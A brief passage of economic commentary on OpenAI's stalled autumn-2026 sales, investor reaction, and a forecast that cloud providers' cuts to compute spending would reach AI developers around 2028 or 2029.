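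OpenAI's stalled sales in autumn 2026 are a small test of how investors respond when revenue disappoints. The company cut the amount it hoped to raise by a third and its target valuation by about a tenth. Investors became more cautious but did not withdraw. However, two months of flat revenue is only a mild disappointment, and the industry as a whole has not yet had a bad year.

A sudden drop in compute spending now seems more likely to begin with the cloud companies that build the data centres, because they invest far more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn. If the cloud companies cut their orders in 2027, chips and data centres already under contract would keep arriving for a year or two, so AI developers would not feel most of the shortage until 2028 or 2029.
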